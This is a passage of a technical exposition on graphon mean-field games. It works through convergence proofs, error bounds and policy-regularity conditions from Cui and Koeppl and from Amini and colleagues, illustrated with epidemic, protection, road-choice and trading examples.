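We still need to compare F_i(π̂) with C_i(π̂). In both games the player draws its first state from μ_0 and uses π̂. Let X_t be its state in the finite game, where it faces the random aggregate G_t^i, and let X̂_t be its state in the limit game, where it faces the deterministic aggregate G_t^{i/N}.

Cui and Koeppl's Lemma A.1 makes two claims about large N. They hold for all but a small share of the players, and uniformly over π̂:

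- E g(X_t) is close to E g(X̂_t) for every bounded function g of the state.
- E h(X_t, G_t^i) is close to E h(X̂_t, G_t^{i/N}) for every bounded function h of the state and the aggregate that is Lipschitz in the aggregate.

The proof is by induction over time. At time 0 the two states have the same distribution. Assuming the claim about g holds at time t, we get from one expectation of h to the other by first replacing the other players' actual states with their limit distributions. This changes the expectation little because the population stays close to the limit. Then we replace player i's actual links with the graphon, which changes the player's aggregate by the row error. This error is small for all but a few players. Finally, we replace X_t with X̂_t. By the claim about g, this also changes the expectation little.

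The claim about h at time t then gives the claim about g at time t + 1. The expected value of g at the next state is E l(X_t, G_t^i), where

l(x, G) = Σ_u π̂_t(u | x) Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, u, G) g(x′).

The claim about h covers this l. It has the same bound as g, and its Lipschitz constant depends on P and on the bound for g but not on π̂, so the estimate is uniform over deviations.

In the finite game, a player's state and its aggregate are correlated. For example, an infected player is likely to have infected neighbours, because it may have caught the disease from them or passed it on. The proof does not need the state and the aggregate to be independent. The aggregate is close to a constant, so its correlation with the player's state has little effect on the expectations.

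The size of the error is easy to follow for a player whose aggregate stays close to its limit. Suppose that E ‖G_t^i − G_t^{i/N}‖ ≤ η at every time, whatever player i does. Let e_t be the sum over x of |Pr(X_t = x) − Pr(X̂_t = x)|. Each stage adds at most L_P η to this difference, so e_t ≤ t L_P η. If no reward exceeds M in absolute value, the expected rewards at time t differ by at most L_r η + M e_t. Adding these up over the T stages gives

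|F_i(π̂) − C_i(π̂)| ≤ η [T L_r + M L_P T(T − 1)/2].

The deviation π̂ does not appear on the right-hand side. The player gains at most twice this amount by deviating, and this bound tends to zero as η does.

Cui and Koeppl's Corollary A.1 states, without explicit constants, that for all but a small share of the players, F_i(π̂) and C_i(π̂) differ by less than any chosen tolerance once N is large enough. For an infinite horizon with discounting, they cut the game off once the remaining rewards hardly matter. With rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = 0.1, their formula gives a cut-off of 57 stages.

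Amini and colleagues use their version of this result twice, once for the deviation and once for the prescribed policy, and allow a share p/2 of exceptional players each time. One use would be enough, because the policies it covers include the prescribed one.

### A deviator who sees everyone

The deviator in Theorem 3 is limited to own-state policies. It may choose one with full knowledge of the network and everyone else's policies, but it cannot react to the other players during the game. Similarly, for identical players, Saldi and colleagues call policies a *Markov–Nash equilibrium* if no player gains by switching to another own-state policy. They reserve "Nash equilibrium" for policies where no player gains even by switching to one that uses the player's own past and the observed distributions m_t.

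When everyone in the left–right game goes left with probability 1/2, a player who cannot see the others gains nothing by deviating. But a player who waits until the others have moved and then picks the emptier side saves about 0.04 on average with 100 players and about 0.004 with 10,000. The saving is proportional to 1/√N, as are the random fluctuations that the player exploits.

Lacker and Soret prove a theorem that covers such a player. In their finite game, a player's policy may depend on the current states of all the players, and the theorem tests the sampled policies against every such deviation. The players' average gain from deviating tends to zero if the networks converge in cut norm, no small set of links carries too much weight, and each player draws its label at random from its own piece of the interval. If the graphon and the players' optimal behaviour also vary continuously with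 the label, the sampled policies form an (ε, p)-equilibrium for almost every choice of labels. The theorem does not cover an epidemic, because neighbours do not affect how a player's state changes in their continuous-time model.

For games like Cui and Koeppl's, where neighbours also affect movements, one can use the Bellman equation instead. Let V_t be the value function of label i/N in the limit game, and suppose that player i is in state x at time t and takes action u. In the limit game, its reward plus the expected value of V_{t+1} at its next state is at most V_t(x). In the finite game the player faces G_t^i instead of G_t^{i/N}, which can raise this sum by at most

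(L_r + L_P max |V_{t+1}|) ‖G_t^i − G_t^{i/N}‖.

Since |V_{t+1}| is at most M(T − t − 1), summing over all stages shows that the player earns at most its best limit payoff plus η [T L_r + M L_P T(T − 1)/2]. The error term is the same as for own-state deviations.

The argument works however the player chooses u, whether from its own state, its memory or a view of the whole population. The bound on how much a deviator changes the aggregates also holds for any such choice, so η stays small even for a deviator who sees everyone. Such a player may gain more than one who sees only itself, as in the left–right game, but that gain also tends to zero for all but a small share of the players.

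### Two claims that do not follow

A limit policy can be nearly optimal in the finite game even if no exact equilibrium of that game is close to it. Suppose that each of N identical players goes left or right, once. A player on the right earns nothing, and a player on the left earns the fraction of all players who are there, itself included. The limit game has two equilibria, one where everyone goes left and one where everyone goes right. If everyone else goes right, a player who goes left earns nothing in the limit game and 1/N in the finite game. "Everyone goes right" is therefore an ε-equilibrium of the finite game with ε = 1/N, as expected from the classical theorem. But going left always earns at least 1/N in the finite game, so for every N the only exact equilibrium is for everyone to go left.

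The convergence problem is the separate question of whether the exact equilibria of finite games approach an equilibrium of the limit game. Lacker and Soret do not address it for their model and note that it was difficult even for identical players.

Near-optimality for each player also doesn't guarantee a good outcome for the group. Each player earns nothing if everyone goes right, but 1 if everyone goes left. Cui and Koeppl study competitive mean-field games, which they distinguish from cooperative mean-field control, where the players pursue a common objective.

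An equilibrium of the limit game may not minimise the average loss, even when it is the only equilibrium. In the game of protection, players with labels below 0.5 protect themselves at equilibrium, and the average loss across the population is 0.266. An unprotected player takes its own exposure into account but not the exposure it causes its neighbours, which is equally large because W is symmetric. The average loss is therefore smallest when exposure at the threshold is half the cost of protection. This puts the threshold at about 0.657 and the average loss at about 0.242, but a player with a label between 0.5 and 0.657 would then do better by going unprotected.

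## Why the population's behaviour follows the limit

The comparison of payoffs works for any player whose neighbourhood aggregate stays close to its limit. The aggregate depends partly on the player's own links, which may be unusual, and partly on the other players' states, which must stay close to the distributions μ_t^α of the limit game. Theorem 2 of Cui and Koeppl shows that they do, even though the players influence one another at every stage and even if one player deviates.

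### What converges

A single player's state does not converge. If label α is infected with probability 0.4 in the limit, the player at that label is still either infected or healthy, however large N is. Only averages over many players converge. Let f(x, α) be a function of state and label with values between −M and M. Its average over the actual population is

μ_t^N(f) = Σ_j ∫ f(X_t^j, α) dα, with α running over player j's piece of [0, 1],

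and its average in the limit game is

μ_t(f) = ∫ Σ_x f(x, α) μ_t^α(x) dα.

Theorem 2 states that E|μ_t^N(f) − μ_t(f)| tends to zero for every such f and every time t, uniformly over who deviates and how. If ‖W_N − W‖ shrinks like 1/√N, so does this error. The theorem makes the same assumptions about the networks and the policy as Theorem 3. Its proof also uses the Lipschitz condition on the transition probabilities, which the theorem's statement does not list.

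If f is 1 for infected players and 0 for healthy ones, μ_t^N(f) is the infected share of the population. On a network, a share like this does not determine a player's exposure. In the game of protection, the players with labels above 0.5 stay unprotected at equilibrium. If the other half of the population stayed unprotected instead, the unprotected share would be the same, but the exposure of label 1 would be 0.375 rather than 0.125. The average reflects this difference if f also depends on the label. For example, if f(x, β) is W(1, β) when x is "unprotected" and 0 otherwise, its average is the exposure of label 1.

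The function f must be fixed before the players' states are drawn. Suppose each player is infected independently with probability 0.4, and f is chosen afterwards to equal 1 at each player's actual state and 0 at the other. The population average is 1, but the limit average is close to 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52, so the gap stays near 0.48 for any N.

### Independent players who are not alike

A simple epidemic helps illustrate the proof. There are N = 10,000 players, and each pair is linked with probability 0.5. Every player starts infected with probability 0.4. By time 1, an infected player recovers with probability 0.5, and a healthy player catches the disease with probability equal to its number of infected neighbours divided by N. In the limit, the graphon is 1/2 and everyone's infected aggregate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the infected share at time 1 is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32. The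 players make no decisions, but the theorem covers the epidemic as a game with only one action. Cui and Koeppl point out that their result was among the first for such processes in discrete time.

The proof is by induction over time. At time 0 the players' states are independent, and μ_0^N(f) is the average of N independent numbers

Y_j = N ∫ f(X_0^j, α) dα, again over player j's piece.

These numbers need not have the same distribution, because f may treat different labels differently. The textbook law of large numbers for identical draws therefore does not apply directly, but its proof by variances still works. The average has mean μ_0(f), since every player draws its state from μ_0. Variances of independent numbers add up, and no Y_j can be further than 2M from its mean. The variance of the average is therefore at most N × (2M)²/N² = 4M²/N. The expected absolute error is no larger than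 the standard deviation, so

E|μ_0^N(f) − μ_0(f)| ≤ 2M/√N.

For the infected share among 10,000 players, this bound is 0.02. The true standard deviation is √(0.4 × 0.6/10,000), or about 0.0049. Differences between players' infection probabilities make it smaller if the expected share stays the same. If half the players were infected with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.6, the expected share would still be 0.4, but the standard deviation would fall to about 0.0045.

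### One stage in five replacements

After time 0 the players are no longer independent, because one infected player raises the risk for all its neighbours. But once we know everyone's state at time t, the players' next moves are independent, since each player then makes its own random draw. Cui and Koeppl's induction step uses this. It starts with the actual average μ_{t+1}^N(f) and turns it into the limit average μ_{t+1}(f) by making five replacements, one after another:

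1. the players' next states by their expected outcome, given everyone's state at time t;
2. the finite network W_N by the graphon W;
3. the sampled policies, and the deviator's policy, by the limit policy at every label;
4. the aggregates that the actual states produce by the limit aggregates G_t^α;
5. the actual states at time t by the limit distributions μ_t^α.

The last change leaves the forward equation of the limit game, averaged with f. The total error is at most the sum of the five changes. Replacing the policies adds at most a constant multiple of 1/N to the error, even if the limit policy has finitely many jumps.

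Taking the expected outcome of a stage removes the new randomness in that stage. Given the states at time t, μ_{t+1}^N(f) is an average of N independent numbers, as it was at time 0, so the same calculation gives the bound 2M/√N. If 4,100 players in the epidemic start infected, 100 more than expected, the infected share at time 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.0045 around its forecast.

Replacing the aggregates brings in the errors of the previous stage. Entry x of label α's aggregate, computed with W from the players' actual states, is ∫ W(α, β) g_x(β) dβ, where g_x(β) is 1 if the player at label β is in state x and 0 otherwise. This is the population average at time t of the function that equals W(α, β) for players in state x and 0 for the rest. The limit aggregate is the limit average of the same function. Because this function lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the random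 states, the two averages are close by the induction hypothesis. The Lipschitz condition on P then limits the effect on the next stage. In the epidemic with 4,100 infected players, the infected aggregate is 0.205 instead of 0.2. Since 59 per cent of players are healthy, this raises the forecast for time 1 by 0.59 × 0.005, or about 0.003.

The last replacement also relies on the previous stage. By this point every player uses the limit policy and faces the limit aggregate, so the expected value of f at the next stage depends only on the player's own state and label:

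f′(x, α) = Σ_u π_t^α(u | x) Σ_x′ P(x′ | x, u, G_t^α) f(x′, α).

The error is |μ_t^N(f′) − μ_t(f′)|. Since f′ is an average of values of f, it also lies between −M and M, so the induction hypothesis applies again. In the epidemic, f′ is 0.5 for infected players and 0.2 for healthy ones. An excess of 0.01 in the infected share at time 0 therefore adds (0.5 − 0.2) × 0.01 = 0.003 to the forecast.

The theorem has to cover all bounded functions, even if we only want to know the infected share, because the share at time t + 1 depends on a weighted average at time t, with weights that vary with state and label. That average depends on a different weighted average at time t − 1.

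### Why the operator norm fits

The remaining replacement exchanges the finite network for the graphon while the players' actual states stay as they are. It changes entry x of label α's aggregate by

∫ (W_N(α, β) − W(α, β)) g_x(β) dβ.

By the Lipschitz condition, the average of f then changes by at most M L_P times the sum over x of

∫ | ∫ (W_N(α, β) − W(α, β)) g_x(β) dβ | dα.

The induction hypothesis can't be applied to g_x, because g_x is known only after the states have been drawn. This function also depends on the network, since players with many links are more likely to catch the disease. A guarantee for functions chosen in advance could therefore fail to cover the groups of players that matter.

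The operator norm ‖W_N − W‖_{∞→1} is the largest value of this double integral over all functions g with |g| ≤ 1. Whatever states the players turn out to be in, g_x is one of those functions. The network error is therefore at most M L_P s ‖W_N − W‖_{∞→1}, where s is the number of states. This holds for every outcome of the random draws and not only on average. (Cui and Koeppl's bound has a further factor of s because their Lipschitz constant limits each transition probability separately.)

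*Optimal graphon estimation in cut distance* (2017) gives the norm in an equivalent form with two test functions:

‖W‖_{∞→1} = sup over |h| ≤ 1, |g| ≤ 1 of | ∫∫ W(α, β) h(α) g(β) dα dβ |.

Setting h(α) to 1 where the inner integral over β is positive and to −1 where it is negative recovers the earlier form. In the proof, g describes the neighbours' states and h weights the resulting errors at each label. Convergence in cut norm gives the same rate, because the two norms differ by at most a factor of four.

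In the coin-toss network with 10,000 players, the number of a player's neighbours, divided by N, differs from 1/2 by about 0.004 on average. This is the network error if everyone is infected, so that g = 1 everywhere. An adversary who chose whom to infect after studying the whole network could make the error only moderately larger. The operator norm of W_N − W bounds the error for every g, and a standard result on the eigenvalues of random matrices shows that this norm is roughly 1/√N or less, which is 0.01 here. Coin-toss networks therefore converge fast enough for the 1/√N rate in Theorem 2. The average of |W_N − W| would also bound the error for every g, but in this network it is 1/2 for every N.

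The network error in the infected share is far smaller than the bound. In the epidemic it is typically about 0.00002, because healthy players with too many infected neighbours offset those with too few. The general proof cannot use this cancellation, because f may give the two groups opposite signs.

The proof does not strictly need convergence in operator norm. The network that links every odd-numbered player to every even-numbered one, and has no other links, never approaches the constant graphon 1/2 in this norm. But each player is still linked to half the population, and about 40 per cent of its neighbours start infected, so the epidemic follows the limit anyway. We could prove this by replacing the players' states with their limit distributions first and the network afterwards. Then g_x(β) becomes μ_t^β(x), which is not random, and only the errors for these functions have to vanish.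 But we would have to know the limit distributions to check that condition, whereas convergence in operator norm covers every policy and every game at once.

The norm averages over labels, so the population can follow the limit even if some players have entirely the wrong neighbours. If we cut all the links of 100 players in the epidemic, the expected infected share at time 1 falls only from 0.32 to about 0.3176. It falls partly because the isolated players cannot catch the disease and partly because the others have lost one per cent of their contacts.

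### Adding up the errors

Let a_t be the largest value of E|μ_t^N(f) − μ_t(f)| over all functions f with values between −1 and 1. For functions bounded by M, we simply multiply by M. Together, the five bounds give

a_{t+1} ≤ (1 + s L_P) a_t + 2/√N + s L_P ‖W_N − W‖_{∞→1} + c/N, with a_0 ≤ 2/√N.

The constant c comes from replacing the policies. In the factor 1 + s L_P, the 1 comes from the players' own earlier states and s L_P from the aggregates they face. If a_t tends to zero as N grows, every term on the right does too, and so does a_{t+1}. By induction, a_t tends to zero at every stage of a game with a fixed number of stages, although the constants grow from one stage to the next.

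If the network term is at most a constant divided by √N, then so is a_t at every stage. Cui and Koeppl note that this is also the known rate for uncontrolled continuous-time diffusions on networks. If the networks converge more slowly, this argument gives only the slower rate.

The inequality is much better at proving convergence than at predicting the size of the error. In the epidemic, s = 2, L_P = 2 and c = 0. With 10,000 players it gives

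a_1 ≤ 5 × 0.02 + 0.02 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.16.

The infected share at time 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.0053, hardly more than at time 0. Much of the difference between this value and the bound arises because the bound must hold for every f and adds up errors that are partly independent.

### What the population's fluctuations do to one player

Averages over the whole population also describe one player's surroundings, because a player's aggregate is itself such an average. If f(y, β) is W_N(i/N, β) when y = x and 0 otherwise, then μ_t^N(f) is entry x of player i's actual aggregate, computed with its actual links. The limit average μ_t(f) is what the same links would give if every neighbour had its limit distribution. By Theorem 2, the two are close.

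This holds for every player, however unusual its neighbourhood, because f always lies between 0 and 1. If the networks converge at rate 1/√N, the expected difference is at most C/√N, with the same constant C for every player. An isolated player has no such error because its aggregate is always zero.

The population's behaviour follows the limit because no neighbour has a weight of more than 1/N. Consider a player with d neighbours who are infected independently with probability 0.4. The player's infected aggregate has standard deviation √(0.24 d)/N. In a population of 10,000, this is about 0.005 for a player linked to everyone and 0.0005 for a player with 100 neighbours. The player with 100 neighbours has a larger relative error, because its aggregate averages only about 0.004, but the rewards and transitions depend on the absolute error. If the aggregate were divided by the number of neighbours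 instead of N, this player's aggregate would have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and adding players elsewhere in the network would not reduce that standard deviation.

The row error, which comes from a player's own links, can still be large for a small fraction of the players.

Theorem 2 is stated for one fixed f at a time, but the function used here changes with N and with the player. The theorem still applies because the bounds in its proof depend on f only through M, so the same N makes the error small for every function with the same M. Amini and colleagues make this explicit in their version by taking the supremum over all functions with the same bound, and over all deviations, and carrying it through the induction.

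### When players respond to actions

In a financial market, a trader may care less about how many shares others hold than about how fast they are selling. Amini and colleagues therefore let each player respond to a number that depends on its neighbours' actions as well as their states:

Z_t^i = (1/N) Σ_j ζ_ij φ_t(X_t^j, π_t^j(X_t^j)).

Here ζ_ij is a weight between 0 and 1, π_t^j(x) is the action that player j's policy prescribes in state x, and φ_t measures the influence of a player's state and action on others. If φ_t(x, a) = a, then Z_t^i is a weighted sum of the others' trading rates, divided by N. In the limit game, the corresponding number for label α is

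Z_t^α = ∫ W(α, β) Σ_x φ_t(x, π_t^β(x)) μ_t^β(x) dβ.

Actions would seem to require a separate convergence theorem, but a player's action in this model is a fixed function of time, its state and its policy. Once the limit policy is in place, the action depends only on state and label. The influence φ_t(y, π_t^β(y)) is then simply another function of state and label, and the induction still needs to follow only states. The test function for the aggregates becomes

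f(y, β) = W(α, β) φ_t(y, π_t^β(y)).

If φ_t never exceeds C_φ in absolute value, neither does f, so the induction hypothesis covers it.

The network error changes just as little. The function multiplying W_N − W is now φ_t evaluated at each player's actual state and the action the limit policy prescribes there. This function is random, as before, but its values lie between −C_φ and C_φ, so the average error in the aggregates is at most C_φ ‖W_N − W‖_{∞→1} for every outcome of the random draws.

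The policies need more care, because replacing them now changes both how players move and what their neighbours see at that same stage. To control both effects, Amini and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities and φ_t are Lipschitz in the action, and that the limit policy is Lipschitz in the label, with no jumps. If L_π is the policy's Lipschitz constant and no action exceeds C_A in absolute value, the sampled actions, including the deviator's, differ from the limit actions by at most (L_π + 2C_A)/N on average over the labels. Both effects are therefore of order 1/N.

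With these bounds, their Proposition 5.2 extends Cui and Koeppl's Lemma A.1 to aggregates that depend on actions. The lemma compares one player's path in the two games. The error from random fluctuations is again small for every player.

In the trading example of Amini and colleagues, trading rates lie between −5 and 5, where a negative rate means selling. When all traders affect one another equally, the computed limit aggregate stays near −2.5 for most of the period. With 10,000 traders acting independently, the aggregate would fluctuate around its mean with a standard deviation of at most 5/√10,000 = 0.05. One deviating trader can directly change the aggregate by at most 10/10,000 = 0.001.

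The argument so far does not cover players who randomise their actions, as they do in the left–right game. When actions are random, the players' states no longer determine the aggregates, and the players' next states are linked through the actions of their common neighbours. Conditioning on the actions as well as the states makes the next states independent again. The random choice of actions then adds a sixth error, which the variance calculation from time 0 bounds by 2C_φ/√N in each player's aggregate.

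## How discontinuous policies are handled

Each player in the finite game represents a piece of the interval [0, 1], but its policy comes from the label i/N at the right-hand end of that piece. The proof that the population follows the limit therefore has to replace the sampled policies with the limit policy at every label. This replacement changes little if the limit policy varies slowly with the label. However, optimal policies often jump, and the theorem that a limit equilibrium exists allows policies that are much less regular.

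### Why optimal policies jump

Let Q_t^α(x, u) be the expected return to an agent with label α that takes action u in state x at time t and acts optimally afterwards. The Bellman equation of the limit game maximises Q over u. Q depends on α only through the aggregates. If W is Lipschitz, the aggregates of two labels at distance h differ by at most L_W h, so Q varies continuously with α. With finitely many actions, however, the best action can change only by switching from one to another.

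In the game of protection, the probability of protection drops from 1 to 0 at label 0.5. Every equilibrium has this jump, so a theorem about continuous policies alone would not cover the game.

When Q is continuous in the label, a player at a jump is indifferent. If one action is best just to the left of a label and another just to the right, both are best at the label itself. (If the graphon jumps, as at a border between communities, the policy can jump without any indifference.)

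### The cost of finitely many jumps

Consider player j's piece of the interval. The finite game uses the policy π^{j/N} on the whole piece, while the limit game uses π^α at each label α. To bound the policy error, we average |π_t^{j/N}(u | x) − π_t^α(u | x)| over all labels. Suppose that the policy has D jumps and that, between jumps, no action probability changes by more than L times the distance between labels. The average then has three parts:

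- In a piece without a jump, no label is further than 1/N from j/N, so the difference is at most L/N. Together these pieces have length at most 1 and contribute at most L/N.
- At most D pieces contain a jump. Cui and Koeppl bound the difference there by 2, and each piece has length 1/N, so these pieces contribute at most 2D/N.
- A deviating player may use any policy at all. Its piece contributes at most 2/N.

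If there are s states and k actions, and the function f whose average we follow lies between −M and M, the policy error is at most

s k M (L + 2D + 2)/N.

This is the term c/N in the recursion for the population error. The bound is loose, since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

In the game of protection with 101 players, player 51 has the label 51/101, or about 0.50495, and represents the piece from 0.49505 to 0.50495, with the jump at its middle, 0.5. Player 51 stays unprotected, which is right for its own label, but in the limit the labels between 0.49505 and 0.5 protect themselves. A mass of 0.00495 has the wrong action, and the unprotected share of the population is 0.50495 instead of 0.5. Without a deviator, the general bound for this error is 8/101, or about 0.08. With 100 players, the jump falls exactly on player 50's label. That player stays unprotected, although in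 the limit its whole piece except the endpoint protects itself, so the mass with the wrong action is 0.01.

Player 51 is nearly indifferent between the two actions, since its exposure in the limit is 0.3106 and protection costs 0.3125, which makes staying unprotected better by only 0.0019. For the other players, the misplaced mass raises exposure by at most 0.00495. Chance differences in links have a much larger effect, with a standard deviation of about 0.034 for player 50 in a network of 100.

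The proof relies only on the jump lying in a short piece, not on player 51 being nearly indifferent, so the bound also holds for policies that jump where players have strong preferences.

### An optimal policy that fails

The theorem is false without some regularity in the label. In the left–right game, with the two sides now called road A and road B, each player's penalty is the share of all players on its road. Everyone is linked to everyone else, so W = 1, and in a limit equilibrium half the population takes each road. In one such equilibrium, players with labels below 0.5 take A and the others take B.

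If we change this policy so that every rational label takes A, the split remains even because the rational labels have total length zero. Both roads still cost 1/2, so every label's choice is optimal. The new policy is therefore a limit equilibrium even under Cui and Koeppl's definition, which requires optimality at every label.

In the finite game, however, player i has the rational label i/N, so all N players take road A and each has a cost of 1. Any player who switched to B alone would have a cost of 1/N, a gain of 1 − 1/N. For any ε < 1 and p < 1, the sampled policies therefore do not form an (ε, p)-equilibrium once N is large.

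The game meets every other assumption of the theorem. Complete networks converge to W = 1, the payoff is Lipschitz, and no player's state affects the choice of action. But the policy is discontinuous at every label above 0.5, because rational and irrational labels lie arbitrarily close together. Replacing the sampled policies with the limit policy therefore changes the action on half the interval for every N.

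Each player's action would be a best response if half of the others took each road, but the sampled players do not split evenly. The limit policy must therefore be optimal at the sampled labels, and sampling it must also produce roughly the same population as in the limit.

Lacker and Soret avoid the difficulty by drawing each player's label at random from its piece of the interval. A random label is irrational with probability 1, so about half of the players take each road. The same method works for any measurable policy, because such a policy is close to a continuous one on average over labels. The expected policy error therefore tends to zero as the pieces shrink.

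### What the existence theorem leaves open

Cui and Koeppl's existence theorem only guarantees a policy that is measurable in the label. Their proof allows any action at a label where the player is indifferent, so the resulting policy could be the two-roads policy above. Their theorem about finite games assumes an equilibrium whose policy is Lipschitz apart from finitely many jumps, but they do not prove that such an equilibrium exists.

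*Hypergraphon Mean Field Games* (Cui, KhudaBukhsh and Koeppl, 2022) extends the theory to players who interact in groups of three or more. It also defines policies as measurable functions of the label. Its model includes ordinary networks and so allows the two-roads policy, which means that measurability alone cannot guarantee near-optimality.

Cui and Koeppl regard the condition on the policy as technical. They point out that policies computed by neural networks typically satisfy it, as do policies that switch between finitely many regimes as the label varies. But some games have no equilibrium that satisfies it. Let

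W(α, β) = 1/2 + g(α) + g(β), with g(α) = 0.1 α² sin(1/α) and g(0) = 0.

This graphon is Lipschitz and lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose that each player decides once whether to join a club. A player who joins receives a payoff equal to the number of its neighbours divided by N, minus a fee of 1/2 + ∫ g(β) dβ, and a player who stays out receives nothing. In the limit, the payoff from joining is g(α) for a player with label α, which changes sign at α = 1/π, 1/(2π), 1/(3π), .... Players have a strict preference except at these points and at zero, so every equilibrium policy jumps infinitely many times as the label approaches zero.

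The sampled policies still reproduce the population. The switches are less than 1/N apart near zero, but only over a short interval of labels. About 1.13√N of the N pieces contain a switch (roughly 113 when N = 10,000). The policy error is therefore at most of order 1/√N, like the error from random fluctuations.

This suggests a weaker condition, that the limit policy be continuous at almost every label. If the policy is continuous at a label α, then as N grows, the right-hand end of the piece containing α approaches α, so the sampled policy used on that piece approaches π^α. The difference between the two policies therefore tends to zero at almost every label. Since the difference is also bounded, its average over labels tends to zero. Cui and Koeppl's proof uses the policy's regularity only to show that this average tends to zero, so their conclusion holds under the weaker condition, though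 without a rate for the policy error.

Often this condition follows from optimality. If a label has a single best action in every state and at every time, the continuity of Q implies that nearby labels have the same best actions, so a policy that takes a best action in every state is constant near that label. Such a policy can be discontinuous only at labels where actions tie for best in some state at some time. If those labels have total length zero, as they do in the games of protection and of joining a club, the condition does not have to be assumed separately. In the two-roads game, every label has a tie, so this argument does not apply.

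A policy with bounded variation is enough for a rate of 1/N. Let V be the total amount by which the action probabilities change, summed over all actions, as the label moves from 0 to 1. Within a player's piece, the limit policy differs from the sampled one by at most the limit policy's variation on that piece. Multiplying this bound by the piece's length, 1/N, and summing over all pieces gives an average difference of at most V/N for each state, before we add the deviator's contribution.

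Every policy that is Lipschitz apart from finitely many jumps has finite variation, as do some policies with infinitely many jumps whose sizes have a finite sum. Finite variation is sufficient for the error to tend to zero, but not necessary. For example, the policy for joining a club has infinite variation, yet its error still tends to zero.

### Policies that are constant on classes of labels

Theorem 5 of Cui and Koeppl closes the gap by using an approximate equilibrium whose policy has finitely many jumps by construction. They cut [0, 1] into M classes, choose a representative label α_m in each, and give everyone in a class the representative's policy. If the classes have equal length, representative α_m faces the aggregate

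(1/M) Σ_n W(α_m, α_n) μ_t^{α_n}.

If we treat the class as part of a player's state, this is a classical mean-field game with finitely many states, so it has an equilibrium whenever r and P are continuous. The equilibrium policy is constant on each class, so L = 0 and there are at most M − 1 jumps.

The policy is optimal only for the representatives, and only against an approximate population. To bound what another label could gain by deviating, the proof replaces the true limit population with the approximate one, then the label with its representative. The representative cannot gain by deviating from the prescribed policy, so the proof switches to that policy and reverses the two replacements. Each of the four replacements changes the payoff by an amount that tends to zero as M grows, because labels in the same class have nearly the same aggregate.

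One example is the game of protection with five equal classes, each represented by its midpoint. The two lowest classes protect themselves and the two highest do not. The representative of the middle class, label 0.5, must be indifferent, which requires that class to stay unprotected with probability 29/60. The policy therefore has an intermediate step between labels 0.4 and 0.6, whereas the exact equilibrium policy jumps once from full protection to none. In the limit, no label could gain more by deviating than label 0.6, which could gain about 0.019 by staying unprotected for certain.

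Given ε and p, Cui and Koeppl first choose M large enough that no label can gain more than ε/3 in the limit. They then fix the resulting policy and choose N large enough that the finite and limit payoffs differ by less than ε/3 for all but a fraction p of the players. The three brackets in the comparison of payoffs then add up to less than ε.

Reversing this order can fail. In the two-roads game with 1,000 classes, sending the odd-numbered classes along A and the even-numbered ones along B exactly solves the game among the representatives. But with 500 players, label i/500 is the right-hand end of class 2i, so everybody takes B. The problem can persist even when there are more players than classes. With 1,500 players, 1,000 take B and 500 take A, and a player on B could gain about a third by switching. With 100,000 players, the split is even because each class contains exactly 100.

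Cui and Koeppl's simulations had too few players for this proof to give a useful bound. They used about 100 classes and at most 100 players, so the jump term 2M/N was at least about 2. The simulated payoffs still approached their limits as N grew. A plausible reason is that neighbouring classes had similar policies, so most jumps were small and the total variation was far below the maximum for that many jumps.

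### Smoothing the choice

A softmax policy removes the jumps by choosing better actions with higher probability, instead of always choosing the best:

π_t^α(u | x) = exp(Q_t^α(x, u)/η) / Σ_u′ exp(Q_t^α(x, u′)/η).

The temperature η > 0 controls the smoothing. At a high temperature the player chooses almost at random, and as η falls to zero the player puts nearly all the probability on the best actions. Cui and Koeppl prove that such a policy is Lipschitz in the population's distributions, which they need to show that their algorithm converges. The policy is also Lipschitz in the label when W is Lipschitz, because the label affects Q only through the aggregates.

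With two actions, the probability of either one changes at most 1/(4η) times as fast as the difference between their values. In the game of protection, exposure changes with the label at a rate of at most 0.5, so the policy has a Lipschitz constant of at most 0.125/η, which is 12.5 for η = 0.01. Smoothing also reduces the player's expected payoff, because the player sometimes takes the worse action. For a single choice between two actions, the expected loss is at most 0.28η, or 0.0028 here. This raises the upper bound on the middle bracket in the comparison of payoffs from zero to 0.0028.

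Lowering the temperature reduces this loss but makes the policy steeper, which worsens the bound L/N. The total variation V does not grow in the same way. In the game of protection, the probability of protection falls steadily from label 0 to label 1, so V is at most 2 at every temperature. Smoothing also resolves ties. In the two-roads game, it makes players at every label choose each road with probability 1/2, so sampling the policy at rational labels does no harm.

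### When payoffs are strongly concave

Amini and colleagues let players choose an action from an interval, such as a trading rate, and assume that the reward is concave enough in the action to outweigh any convexity that the transition probabilities add to the player's expected future reward. The player's objective Q is then strongly concave in the action, with a second derivative of at most −λ for some λ > 0. Exactly one action therefore maximises Q, so the best action cannot jump between distant values.

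The theorem on finite games nevertheless assumes separately that the equilibrium policy is Lipschitz in the label. Strong concavity may already imply this, depending on how the label enters the problem.

In their existence proof, rewards and transitions may depend directly on the label. There they compare the functions Q of two labels by value. If these functions differ by at most δ at every action, strong concavity implies that their maximisers are at most

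2√(δ/λ)

apart. When δ is proportional to the distance h between the labels, this gives only a bound proportional to √h. Such a policy is continuous, but it need not be Lipschitz.

Comparing slopes gives a stronger result. A function's slope is zero at a maximum inside the interval, so if the slopes of the two functions differ by at most δ′, their maximisers are at most δ′/λ apart. A similar argument covers maxima at the ends of the interval. Amini and colleagues use this to show that the best action is Lipschitz in the aggregate and in the player's future values. All players in their finite game have the same rewards and transitions, so a player's label affects the best action only through the aggregates. If the graphon is Lipschitz, the aggregates are Lipschitz in the label, and so is the policy. The separate assumption then holds, provided that players take the unique best action even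 in states they never reach.

The assumption that the optimal policy is Lipschitz can fail when the graphon is only continuous. Let W(α, β) = √(αβ), and suppose that each player chooses one action a between 0 and 1 and receives the strongly concave payoff −(a − Z)²/2, where Z is the density of the player's links. In the limit Z = (2/3)√α, so the only optimal action for a player with label α is (2/3)√α. This policy rises too steeply near label 0 to be Lipschitz, so the theorem of Amini and colleagues, as stated, does not apply to this game.

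The policy error still vanishes as N grows. The action rises from 0 to 2/3 as the label goes from 0 to 1, so its average error from sampling is at most 2/(3N). Even if we knew only that a policy changes by at most a constant times √h over a distance h, the error would be at most a constant divided by √N.

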